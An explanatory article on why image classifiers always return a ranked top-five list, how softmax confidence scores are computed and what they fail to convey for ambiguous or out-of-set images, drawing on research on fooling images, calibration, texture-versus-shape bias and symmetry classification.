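# Forced labels for ambiguous and unfamiliar images: how image classifiers rank their answers and what the confidence scores mean

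## Why a classifier always returns a ranked list of labels

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and gives it a label, such as "strawberry" or "container ship". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers on pictures that people have already labelled. Before training begins, the builders choose the list of possible labels, called the label set, and it stays fixed from then on. The best-known label set has 1,000 entries and comes from ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that made it the field's standard test.

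People show these programs strawberries and ships, but also abstract paintings, inkblots, wallpaper and household objects that aren't on the list of labels. The program still returns a few labels, best first, with a percentage beside each. If a photograph of a kaleidoscope pattern gets a label at 87%, the way that number is calculated doesn't justify concluding that the labelled object is probably there, or that the pattern looks 87% like it.

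### From pixels to a ranked list

None of ImageNet's 1,000 labels fits the kaleidoscope pattern, a ring of coloured shards repeated around a centre. The network receives the picture as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total. Layers of multiplication and addition condense this grid into a shorter list, the feature vector, which has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015. Roughly, training makes these entries differ between the listed classes, and some are higher for images with fur while others are higher for images with wheels or thin parallel lines. The kaleidoscope pattern has plenty of edges, colours and repetition, so the network computes a feature vector for it as it does for any other picture.

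The network then computes one raw score per class, the logit. The usual formula, as *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023) gives it, is

logit for class k = (weights for class k) · (feature vector) + (a constant for class k)

where the dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. Each class has its own 2,048 weights and its own constant. Here the forced answer begins. A weighted sum always comes out as some number, so all 1,000 classes get a score for every picture, and the calculation has no step at which it could stop for want of a match. Newer networks have not changed this. The baseline in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) uses a modern pretrained network, DINOv2, to produce the feature vector, and then puts the same kind of weighted sum on top, with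 one logit for each known kind of plankton.

Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, which makes them awkward to read. The softmax formula turns them into percentages. If z_k is the logit of class k and there are K classes, then

softmax_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. With three classes and logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They sum to 11.11, so the softmax values are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Most people call the largest of these values the classifier's confidence. Finally, the program sorts the classes by score, which always succeeds, and prints the k highest as the top-k list.

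The same lead in logits can give the top class a low percentage or a near-certain one, depending on how many classes the builders listed. Suppose one class has a logit of 5 and every other class has a logit of 0. The top class's exponential is about 148, and each of the others is 1. With 1,000 classes, the others add up to 999, so the top class gets only about 13%. With ten classes, they add up to 9, and the top class gets about 94%. In the 1,000-class case, the top class would need a logit of about 10 to reach a similar percentage, 96%.

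The margin is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest, and it determines the ratio between the top two percentages. A margin of 1 makes the first percentage 2.7 times the second, and a margin of 5 makes it 148 times the second. A large margin can still occur with low confidence, as in the 13% case, where the top label is far ahead of each other label but has only a small share of the total.

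If all 1,000 logits are equal, every class gets 0.1%, which is the lowest possible top score from a 1,000-class softmax. The program still prints a top five, in whatever order the sorting routine leaves ties.

### What the training pictures leave out

The case for reading softmax values as probabilities comes from how the network is trained. For each training picture, the procedure computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax value on the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct label 90%, and about 2.3 if it gives it 10%. The procedure then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over millions of pictures. If pictures that look a certain way are labeled "chair" 70% of the time and "sofa" 30% of the time, a network gets the lowest average penalty by returning exactly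 70% and 30% for them. *Recognition Awareness* (2021) credits John Bridle, who introduced softmax to machine learning, with showing that the output of a well-trained classifier approaches the true class probabilities.

But every picture in that argument has a correct label in the set, because training cannot compute the penalty without one. Training never includes a kaleidoscope pattern labelled "none of these", so it never penalises the network for a confident answer to one or pushes it to spread its scores evenly across the labels.

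*Latent Cognizance* (2021) makes the missing condition explicit. On its reading, a softmax value is the probability of a label given the picture and given that the picture belongs to one of the trained classes. Getting rid of the condition takes one more factor:

P(label k is right) = softmax_k × P(some label in the set is right)

Suppose the top label for the kaleidoscope pattern has a softmax value of 90%, and the chance that any of the 1,000 labels fits is 1%. Then the chance that the top label is right is 90% of 1%, or 0.9%. The network supplies only the 90%. Leaving out the other factor does no harm in ordinary testing, because the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures and some label almost always fits. For a picture that certainly fits no label, the 90% is only an estimate of how likely the top label would be if one of the labels did fit, and no count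 of cases could show whether that estimate was good. In *Improving Deep Network Robustness to Unknown Inputs with Objectosphere*, Dhamija, Gunther and Boult (2019) attribute this limitation to the softmax formula, which by construction cannot return "none of the known classes".

In the essay *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, the engineer Pete Warden describes how his team at a company called Jetpac demonstrated AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, on a phone. When people pointed the phone at a plate, it returned "toilet seat", and for their own faces it returned "oxygen mask" or "seat belt". Years later, a team wrote to Warden about a similar problem with its app for diagnosing plant diseases. The app worked well on leaves but reported a damaged crop when someone pointed it at a computer keyboard.

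The plate and the faces were mislabeled for different reasons. ImageNet had no label for plates, and Warden's explanation is that a toilet was the closest white circular object on the list. ImageNet had no label for people either, but most of its photographs of oxygen masks and seat belts included faces, so a face was valid evidence for those labels in training. That label came from what tends to appear together in the photographs, since a face looks nothing like a seat belt. These are an engineer's recollections, and Warden did not examine the network to check the explanations, though the one about faces at least rests on a fact about the training pictures. They do show that the top label for an unlisted object need not be the listed object that a person would find most similar.

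Warden points out a second hidden condition, which is that softmax values are reliable only if each label is as common in use as it was in training. For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of two birds might return 60% for one and 40% for the other. If it is used in a forest where the first bird makes up only 1% of the two, the corrected weights are 0.60 × 0.01 and 0.40 × 0.99, and the first bird's share drops from 60% to about 1.5%. Warden gives the example of an animal classifier used in the Amazon that has a penguin label, where presumably every penguin it reports is a mistake. Anyone who knows the local frequencies can make this correction. Correcting for pictures outside the label set is harder, because the softmax output has no entry for them to reweight. Builders can add an "unknown" class, but that creates other problems.

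### What normalising discards

Dividing by the sum has a cost. Add the same amount to every logit and each exponential grows by the same factor, which then cancels out of the fraction. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The sigmoid function, which turns each logit into a percentage separately by the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), keeps the level:

| Logits | Softmax values | Separate sigmoid values |
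|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 88%, 73%, 50% |
| (12, 11, 10) | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | all above 99.99% |
| (−8, −9, −10) | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | all below 0.04% |

If we read the raw scores as evidence, the second row seems to describe a picture that matches all three classes very well, and the third a picture that matches none. After softmax the rows are identical. If a kaleidoscope pattern produced the third row, the user would see the same 66.5% for it as for a decent photograph of the winning class.

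Cross-entropy training doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits, so the level that softmax discards isn't necessarily a reliable sign of whether a picture is familiar. The loss depends only on the softmax value of the correct class. It pushes each wrong class's logit down in proportion to that class's softmax value, and the correct class's logit up in proportion to the gap between its softmax value and 100%. With logits (2, 1, 0) and the first class correct, the pushes are 0.335 up, 0.245 down and 0.090 down, which add up to zero. The loss therefore never rewards a network for giving familiar pictures high logits for all classes and strange pictures low ones. If the level does carry information about strangeness, it does so as a by-product of how the features work, and only experiments can establish how much.

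A builder who wants the level of each score to be meaningful can train with sigmoid outputs from the start, so that each label becomes its own yes-or-no question. Such a network can return 95% for "strawberry" and 95% for "apple" when a bowl holds both, and it can return less than 1% for every label. It may not do so for a kaleidoscope pattern if its training pictures all come from ImageNet, because each of those has exactly one "yes" and 999 "no"s, so the training included no picture for which all 1,000 answers were "no". The program can still sort the outputs and print a top five. But a low sigmoid value means that the network found little evidence for that label, while a low softmax value may only mean that many labels have similar scores.

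### Where the top five came from

The convention of listing five labels comes from the ImageNet contest, which ran every year from 2010, and nothing in the mathematics favours that number. Under the rules of the first contest, entrants listed at most five categories per picture, in descending order of confidence (ImageNet, 2010). The same rules applied to the 2012 contest, which AlexNet won (ImageNet, 2012).

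With 1,000 categories and more than a million pictures, it was impractical to label every object in every photograph, so the organisers gave each picture one label. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple. A program could not determine which of the two the annotators had picked, so the organisers let each program name up to five objects and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label. The error on a picture with true label C and answers c_1 to c_5 is 0 if some c_j equals C, and 1 otherwise. A program's score is its average error over all test pictures, regardless of the percentages it gave its answers. The organisers also tried counting only the first answer, and a milder penalty for near misses, such as naming the wrong dog breed. All three measures ranked the entrants in the same order,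 so from 2012 the organisers kept only the five-answer version because it was the simplest.

So the rule assumed a list of objects that are all in the picture. Softmax networks, which took over the contest from 2012, instead produce a list of rival answers to a question that allows only one. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, the total of a probability distribution is fixed, so more weight on one option leaves exactly that much less for the others. Adding a candidate to a plain set doesn't make the rest any less plausible.

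Suppose that annotators looked at many bowls like the one with both fruits and wrote "strawberry" for 60% of them and "apple" for the rest. The network with the lowest training penalty returns strawberry 60%, apple 40% for such a bowl. It should return the same two numbers for a blurred red object that is a strawberry with probability 60% and an apple with probability 40%, so a reader cannot tell from the list whether the picture contains two fruits or one. Similarly, labels two to five for the kaleidoscope pattern are the classes whose weighted sums came closest to the top class's on the same feature vector, not further shapes that the network found among the shards.

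The contest's categories make the competition between labels easy to overlook. No category is a broader version of another (the set includes dog breeds but not "dog"), so a single object should fit only one. But a photograph can contain several objects, and softmax produces one set of scores for the whole photograph.

Because labels compete for shares of 100%, the percentages of related labels can be added. If "chair" has 40% and "sofa" has 35%, then "seat" has 75%. Davis, Liang and colleagues build a method on this in *Hierarchical Semantic Labeling With Adaptive Confidence*. They object that a top-five list leaves the user unsure which label to act on. Their program starts with the top label and uses a separate set of labelled pictures to check how often that label has been right at that softmax value. If the rate is below a chosen threshold, the program moves up a tree of concepts, from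 "chair" to "seat" to "furniture", adding up the softmax values as it goes, until it reaches a label that is reliable enough or the root, which is "unknown". This works well for a chair that might be a sofa, but it helps less with a kaleidoscope pattern that gets 96% on one label, because a high softmax value that has proved reliable on chairs and sofas passes the check immediately and the program never moves up the tree.

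### Ambiguous pictures and pictures outside the set

The chair and the kaleidoscope pattern are examples of two kinds of image that a ranked list doesn't distinguish. An ambiguous image has several defensible labels, or informed people disagree about what it shows. An out-of-distribution image is unlike the pictures in the training data, and often no label in the set is right for it. Some images are both. For example, every viewer may name an inkblot differently, and none of those names is correct.

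Even trained people find it hard to decide whether some pictures fit any of a classifier's labels, yet the classifier gives all of them a top five in the same format. ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to compare classifiers, has 50,000 pictures, and each should have a correct label among the 1,000 classes. A recent project relabelled all of them and could not assign 2,597 to any class. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) had annotators check those 2,597 again using reverse image search, a written description from an AI model, and example pictures of the classes most easily confused with each one. They concluded that 655 showed something identifiable outside the label set, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that had been labelled "electric ray". Another 962 fitted one of the 1,000 classes after all. The annotators could not settle on an answer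 for the remaining 980, sometimes because the object allowed several names and sometimes because the picture was too poor. The earlier project had marked 474 of the pictures as definitely outside the set, but the new annotators confirmed only 205 of those and found a listed object in 197.

Uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or from overlap in the subject matter. If some objects fall between chair and sofa, for example, even a perfect classifier must sometimes split its answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but could look up the word, while the result of the toss can't be known in advance. In classification, they call it "conflict" when training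 examples of several classes overlap and "ignorance" when there are no training examples. A single probability distribution can't show which of the two caused an even split.

An image of an unknown kind does not have to produce evenly split scores. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of recognition outside a fixed list, puts it as "uncertain is not unknown": the system may show little uncertainty about such an image. For example, the softmax value for the kaleidoscope pattern could be 96%.

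The textbook distinction, that more data removes epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, holds only loosely. A second photograph from another angle may show whether an object is a chair or a sofa, so uncertainty that looked aleatoric becomes epistemic. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that lack of knowledge can also remain after any amount of training data. In the proof's example, inputs are either 0 or 1. At input 0 the labels are fair coin flips, and at input 1 the label always equals a hidden bit. All the training data come from input 0, so a million more examples from there reveal nothing about the hidden bit, though one example from input 1 would reveal it. By analogy, a million more photographs of listed objects may not improve how a network handles kaleidoscope patterns.

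A labelled example of a kaleidoscope pattern would help only if there were a suitable label for it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes this as a third kind of uncertainty, ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the categories are adequate. The kaleidoscope pattern belongs here at least as much as under epistemic uncertainty, because full knowledge of the picture would still not make any of the 1,000 labels right. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too simple for what researchers ask of it, and that different papers use the two terms for different mathematical quantities. It seems safest to use them for the reasons an answer may be unreliable, not for two amounts that can be read off a softmax output.

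Different designs could at least report those reasons differently. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe methods that return a set of labels of variable size. One such method estimates, for each class separately, how common pictures like the new one were among that class's training examples, and returns every class for which they were common enough. A clear chair gets one label, an object between chair and sofa gets two, and a kaleidoscope pattern ideally gets none, whereas a top-five list is never empty. The kaleidoscope pattern may still get a label, because estimating how common a kind of picture is takes a great deal of data, and someone has to decide what counts as common enough.

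### Two tests of a confidence score

Most classifiers report a percentage with their answers. Calibration is how closely this stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80% of the top labels given about 80% confidence are correct. A common summary of the gap between confidence and accuracy is the expected calibration error. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated.

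The other test is whether a score puts pictures in a useful order. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of another, with ties counting half. The groups might be right and wrong answers, or pictures from inside and outside the label set. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong answers have 70% and 30%. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

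Confidence scores can be well calibrated but have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. A classifier that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is 0.5. Halving every confidence score leaves the order of the pictures and the AUROC unchanged but removes any calibration the scores had.

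## Which labels abstract and symmetric patterns receive

ImageNet has no label for a kaleidoscope pattern, so the label a classifier assigns depends on which listed class shares a feature with the pattern. That feature can be a small part of the picture. Training rewards a network for telling the listed classes apart, which requires features that one class has and the others lack. If a tight grid of buttons appears in photographs of remote controls and almost nowhere else in the collection, the grid is strong evidence for "remote control" even without the rest of the device.

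Suppose one entry in the feature vector is high for curved red stitching on white. "Baseball" has a weight of 2.5 on this entry, and the other 999 classes have a weight of 0. A picture that contains only stitching has a value of 4 in this entry and 0 in all the others. Ignoring the constants, "baseball" gets a logit of 10 and every other class gets 0, which softmax converts to a 96% score for "baseball". A round outline, a glove or some grass might have raised the logit further, but their absence doesn't lower it. A network could learn to require more than stitching, but the loss favors this only if the training photographs include stitching without a baseball, and they hardly ever do.

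Hertzmann (2019) similarly argues in *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art* that a classifier learns which cues distinguish photographs of violins from photographs of other things, but never has to distinguish photographs from other kinds of images. A drawing or pattern can therefore contain the cues for a class without being at all realistic.

### Patterns evolved for high scores

The best-known experiment on such patterns comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used a computer search to find images that a copy of AlexNet would label with high confidence. They had hoped for recognisable pictures of the classes, but the search produced what they named fooling images, which the network labelled with near certainty although people saw no such object in them.

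Their search was an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps the ones that score better. It stored the best image found so far for each of the 1,000 classes. At each step it picked a stored image, altered it at random and ran the result through AlexNet, without comparing it with any photograph. The altered image replaced the stored image for every class in which it got a higher softmax value.

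Nguyen and colleagues ran the search with two ways of encoding an image. The direct encoding stored three colour numbers for each of 256 by 256 pixels. The numbers started random and changed independently, so the images looked like television static. The indirect encoding stored a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its horizontal and vertical position. If the network passes the horizontal position through a bell-shaped curve, the left and right halves of the image mirror each other. If it passes the vertical position through a sine wave, the image repeats from top to bottom. One small change to the network alters many parts of the image together, so this encoding tends to produce symmetric, repeating patterns. It can also produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used it to breed images by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label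 for these images was often related to the name the breeder had given them.

The median confidence for static across the 1,000 classes was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds of the search, though 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. The median for regular patterns reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the network's median confidence on ImageNet's validation photographs was 60.3% overall, 86.7% on those it labelled correctly and 33.7% on those it got wrong. So a typical regular pattern scored about as high as a typical correctly labelled photograph.

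The labels reflected visible features of the patterns. The "starfish" pattern had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" pattern had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" pattern had a grid of buttons. In one run of the search, three kinds of lizard received similar patterns, and so did three kinds of toy dog. Another run found different patterns for both groups, which suggests that each class has several partial cues, any of which can be enough for a high score.

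Cats and dogs were the hardest classes to find high-scoring patterns for. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, both based on the many breeds in ImageNet, and don't choose between them. The network may have learned dogs more thoroughly because it was trained on so many photographs of them. Or the softmax formula may limit the scores, because a pattern with a high logit for "Japanese spaniel" will probably have a high one for "Blenheim spaniel" too, and if the two logits are equal, neither class can exceed 50%.

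Many of the patterns repeated one element. When the team removed some of the copies by hand, the confidence often dropped, but only slightly. They concluded that the network relied more on small and middle-sized features than on the overall structure of objects, since real photographs rarely show so many copies of the same feature. Some later networks favour repetition because they average each feature across the picture. ResNet-50, for example, averages over a grid of 49 positions. If a feature has the value 2 at ten positions and 0 elsewhere, the average is about 0.41, but if it has the value 2 at every position, the average is 2. AlexNet has no such averaging step, so this can't be the exact reason for the 2014 result, but it suggests that a pattern repeated across the whole frame could score higher than a single copy of its motif.

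### Other networks and the "fooling" class

A label that only one network gives might be an accident of that network's weights. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained two networks with the same design on the same photographs, but from different random starting values. When they showed each network the images evolved on the other, the top labels matched for 64.4% of them. Random labels would match for 0.1%. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the top labels matched for 20.7% of the images evolved on one network and 17.3% of those evolved on the other.

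High confidence carried over much less well. The two networks of the same design gave the same label, each with at least 99% confidence, for only 6.1% of the images. When they agreed on the label, the network used in the search gave the higher confidence 96.6% of the time. A pattern's label seems to depend partly on what many networks learn in common from the training photographs, while near-certain confidence seems to result mostly from the search against one particular network. The search still found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 classes when it used the averaged outputs of three networks.

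One remedy is to give the patterns their own label. Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st class to ImageNet, filled it with 9,000 evolved images (about seven times as many as an ordinary class has) and trained a new network on the enlarged set. When they repeated the search for regular patterns on the new network, median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The new network also put 45 of 70 PicBreeder images into the "fooling" class, although it had never trained on them and people could recognise them. It had apparently learned to detect the style of images that such formulas produce, which is narrower than detecting that no label fits. It might therefore still give an ordinary label to a kaleidoscope pattern in a different style.

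The same remedy failed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The team trained fifteen versions of a digit network in turn, each time adding the images that had fooled earlier versions to the training set. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the set, but the fifteenth version still classified new ones with a median confidence of 99.15%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that images generated by formulas are easier to tell from photographs than from digits, which are also just simple shapes on a plain background.

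Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the searches on AlexNet and on two newer networks. One was ResNet-50. The other was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small squares and computes how each square relates to the others. They ran the searches at the original length, which was 2,000 scored images per class for regular patterns and 8,000 for noise, and then again with 50,000 per class for both. These are the median confidences:

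| Network | Regular patterns, original length | Regular patterns, longer search | Noise, original length | Noise, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 99.15% | 25.89% | 99.91% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 81.82% | 28.67% | 79.51% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 92.41% | 95.08% | 99.49% |

When the search runs for its original length, the AlexNet figures are close to those of 2014, so the old result replicates. But its best-known contrast, between regular patterns and noise, disappears in a longer search. The difference on AlexNet was mostly that regular patterns were quicker to find. On the vision transformer, noise did better than regular patterns from the start. An image therefore doesn't need symmetry or repetition to receive a confident wrong label.

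Gupta and colleagues also tried a "fooling" class, with much less success. After retraining, the median for regular patterns fell from 90.81% to 83.97% on AlexNet and from 79.48% to 75.42% on the vision transformer, but rose from 51.62% to 60.05% on ResNet-50. The exception was the longer noise search on ResNet-50, where the figure fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which computes the weighted sums, and left the features as they were, whereas the 2014 team trained a whole new network. The newer result therefore doesn't contradict the older one, and may only mean that the existing features separated such patterns poorly from photographs.

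### Patterns that nobody optimised

At its original length, the search for regular patterns scores two million images and keeps only 1,000. Those 1,000 images show that confident errors exist for almost every label, but they can't be used to estimate how often a classifier would confidently mislabel a pattern from a wallpaper catalogue or a kaleidoscope.

The explanation that Nguyen and colleagues favour shows how such errors can happen but does not imply that they are common. A classifier divides all possible pictures among its labels, and the region for "starfish" can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image can therefore lie deep inside the region but far from any such photograph. A model that also estimated how probable a picture is could discount the label for such an image, but Nguyen and colleagues could not test this idea because no such model worked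 at the scale of ImageNet in 2014.

To measure how often confident errors happen, researchers need to choose patterns without looking at the network's scores. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) tested methods for detecting unfamiliar pictures, and their test images included 17 sets of 400 simple synthetic images. For each network, they set a confidence threshold that 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures pass and counted how many synthetic images also passed. Plain black, white and grey images never passed on the three networks for which they highlight results. One pattern, abbreviated "hor" in their results, passed 60.5% of the time on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022. The rate was 13.5% on a ConvNeXt first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and 0.2% on a vision transformer with the same kind of extra training.

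In one comparison of a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, the threshold was 38% for both, so a pattern could pass even when its label was very uncertain. The counts also don't show which labels the patterns got. But they make it hard to defend any general figure for how often abstract patterns get confident labels, because the same pattern passed anywhere from almost never to more than half the time, depending on the network. On ConvNeXt, extra training alone changed the pass rate by more than a factor of four.

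Some pictures of patterns have a correct ImageNet label. Researchers often use the Textures collection, which has 5,640 photographs sorted under 47 words such as "striped", as a source of pictures outside ImageNet's label set. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 of them and found that 25.6% of those they could judge showed something ImageNet has a label for. Many of the striped pictures, for example, were of zebras. An earlier team had removed four categories that match ImageNet labels, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", but 20.0% of the remaining pictures still showed an object with an ImageNet label.

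ImageNet's labels include quilts, velvet, mazes, tile roofs, shower curtains and chain-link fences, which are recognizable in photographs largely by their surface patterns. A classifier that labels a repeating ornament "quilt" therefore hasn't clearly made a mistake, but labeling it "tick" would be a mistake unless someone drew the ornament to look like a tick.

### Labels that people would choose too

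The artist Tom White has made abstract drawings that classifiers label as ticks. *Shared Visual Abstractions* (White, 2019) describes the method. A program arranges ink strokes and randomly varies their position, thickness and colour, keeping the changes that raise the score for a chosen class on several networks at once. White then prints the result in ink, photographs the print and runs the photograph through other networks.

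White used six networks to make the tick print and seven more to test it. All 13 gave "tick" a very high score. One of the seven test networks scored the print higher for "tick" than any of the 50 photographs of ticks in ImageNet's validation set. A drawing can contain little besides the cues that separate ticks from other classes, while a photograph also has leaves, skin and blur. High confidence therefore doesn't show that an image resembles a typical photograph of the class.

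White also tested a drawing of an eye, made with networks trained on a separate collection of face and eye photographs. Google's commercial image-labelling service, whose training data White did not know, returned the labels "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash". Hertzmann describes another series by White, in which purely abstract prints set off filters for adult content.

People also agreed with the networks. White showed twelve students four pairs of drawings and asked them to match each pair with one of four words: chicken, tripod, cabbage or starfish. All twelve matched every pair correctly. The survey was small, an artist had picked the drawings for exhibition, and the students had only four words to choose from. But it shows that the label of an abstract image need not be arbitrary.

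More surprisingly, something similar holds for the evolved patterns of 2014, which Nguyen and colleagues had described as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed 48 of them to 200 people. Each pattern came with two labels, AlexNet's own and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 patterns, and people guessed which was the network's. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% by chance, and tended to choose the network's label for 45 of the 48 patterns.

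People could have done this using crude cues, such as choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for any golden blob. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran a second experiment in which the alternative was the network's own second choice, for example "pretzel" against "bagel". People still tended to prefer the network's first choice for 71% of the patterns. This suggests that the order of the top two labels often follows a resemblance that people can also see.

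In another version, people saw all 48 labels at once and were asked "What is this?", with no mention of a machine. They chose the network's label more often than chance for 81% of the patterns. Even with coloured static, people who had to pick the best match for a word such as "robin" chose the network's image more often than chance for all eight images.

The experiments suggest that, among the labels on offer, the network's choice is often the one that people find least bad. In most cases, people probably don't recognise objects in the patterns. The participants had to pick from a list, as the classifier does, and someone who would normally describe an image as "a golden blob" will still choose "bagel" if the other options fit worse. The network's 99% is not further evidence that the label fits, since it is a share of the softmax total and the pattern came from a search for high shares.

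### Texture, parts and overall shape

A classifier could label a kaleidoscope pattern by its shards or by their arrangement. For years the usual view was that the arrangement hardly matters. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People tended to name the shape, while convolutional networks tended to name the texture. In the same year Nicholas Baker and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks do not classify objects by their overall shape.

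In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute how Geirhos and colleagues set up the test. The borrowed textures carried over colours and bits of outline. They also covered the background as well as the object, so the texture's class filled more of the image than the shape's class. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

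Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They either cut pictures into a 3-by-3 or 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the tiles, or smoothed away fine surface detail with a filter that keeps edges. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

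| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

ResNet-50 lost much more from the fine shuffle than from the smoothing, and Burgert and colleagues infer that such networks rely mainly on local shape (the outlines of parts), not texture. But the fine shuffle was also the stronger change. By their own measures, it left less than a fifth of the shape, while the smoothing left about half of the texture, so the comparison between columns is weaker evidence than it looks. Comparisons within a column don't have this problem. They show that modern training more than doubled what ResNet-50 retained under the fine shuffle. EfficientNet did even worse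 than the ResNet-50 with basic training, though, so not every network has moved in this direction.

The coarse shuffle wrecks an object's overall layout, but it had little effect on any network in the table. It had little effect on people either, so it can't show whether a network is able to use the layout. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested that more directly with pairs of images made of the same 16 square tiles in two different arrangements, so the tiles' contents alone can't distinguish the images. One arrangement forms a wolf, for example, and the other an elephant. A network scores a point only if it labels both images correctly, which it would do by chance less than 2% of the time.

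The 86 networks scored from almost zero to nearly the human level. An ordinary vision transformer, trained on labelled photographs, got 23.61% of the pairs right. SigLIP, a vision transformer of the same size that learned from captions, got 77.78%, although the two are about equally accurate on ImageNet (76.35% and 74.96%). DINOv2, which learned from images without any labels, was also among the best. Its score fell sharply in the middle layers when Doshi and colleagues blocked it from combining information between distant parts of the picture, but hardly changed when they blocked only the nearest parts.

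Training on images with scrambled textures, a common way to make networks favour shape in tests like Geirhos's, had little or no effect on this score. A network can apparently learn to ignore texture without learning to use the arrangement of parts. Captions may help with both. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) uses pictures with altered or conflicting textures to compare networks trained with and without language guidance. It concludes that the guidance appears to favour more global features, which fits the results for SigLIP and CLIP.

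All of these tests use pictures of real objects, so they only hint at how networks would label abstract patterns. They suggest that if we rearranged the shards of the kaleidoscope pattern, an older network trained on labelled photographs would be more likely than DINOv2 or SigLIP to give it the same label. The subject of the training pictures also matters. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing hurt the performance of networks trained on satellite and aerial images much more than networks trained on everyday photographs, and that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

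### Networks trained to name the symmetry

ImageNet's labels don't record whether a picture is symmetric, so training on them doesn't require a network to keep that information. The same kind of network can learn symmetry when the labels describe it. Every flat pattern that repeats in two directions belongs to one of 17 types, called wallpaper groups, defined by the rotations, reflections and other movements that leave the pattern unchanged. In *EscherNet 101*, Funk and Liu (2023) trained a small convolutional network to sort patterns into these groups.

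The patterns were generated from patches of random grey noise, so two patterns in the same group need not look alike apart from their symmetry. They were then rotated, shifted and enlarged at random. After training on 48,000 patterns per group, EscherNet sorted 98.9% of new patterns correctly, compared with the 5.9% expected from guessing.

A network might reach such a figure through some side effect of how the patterns were made. Funk and Liu checked this by training simpler classifiers on 100 patterns per group. One that used only a count of small local details got 26.1% right, and one that used the strengths of the waves that make up the image got 7.1%. EscherNet got 93.6% with the same number of patterns. Without the random rotation and enlargement, the classifier that counted local details got 72.5%.

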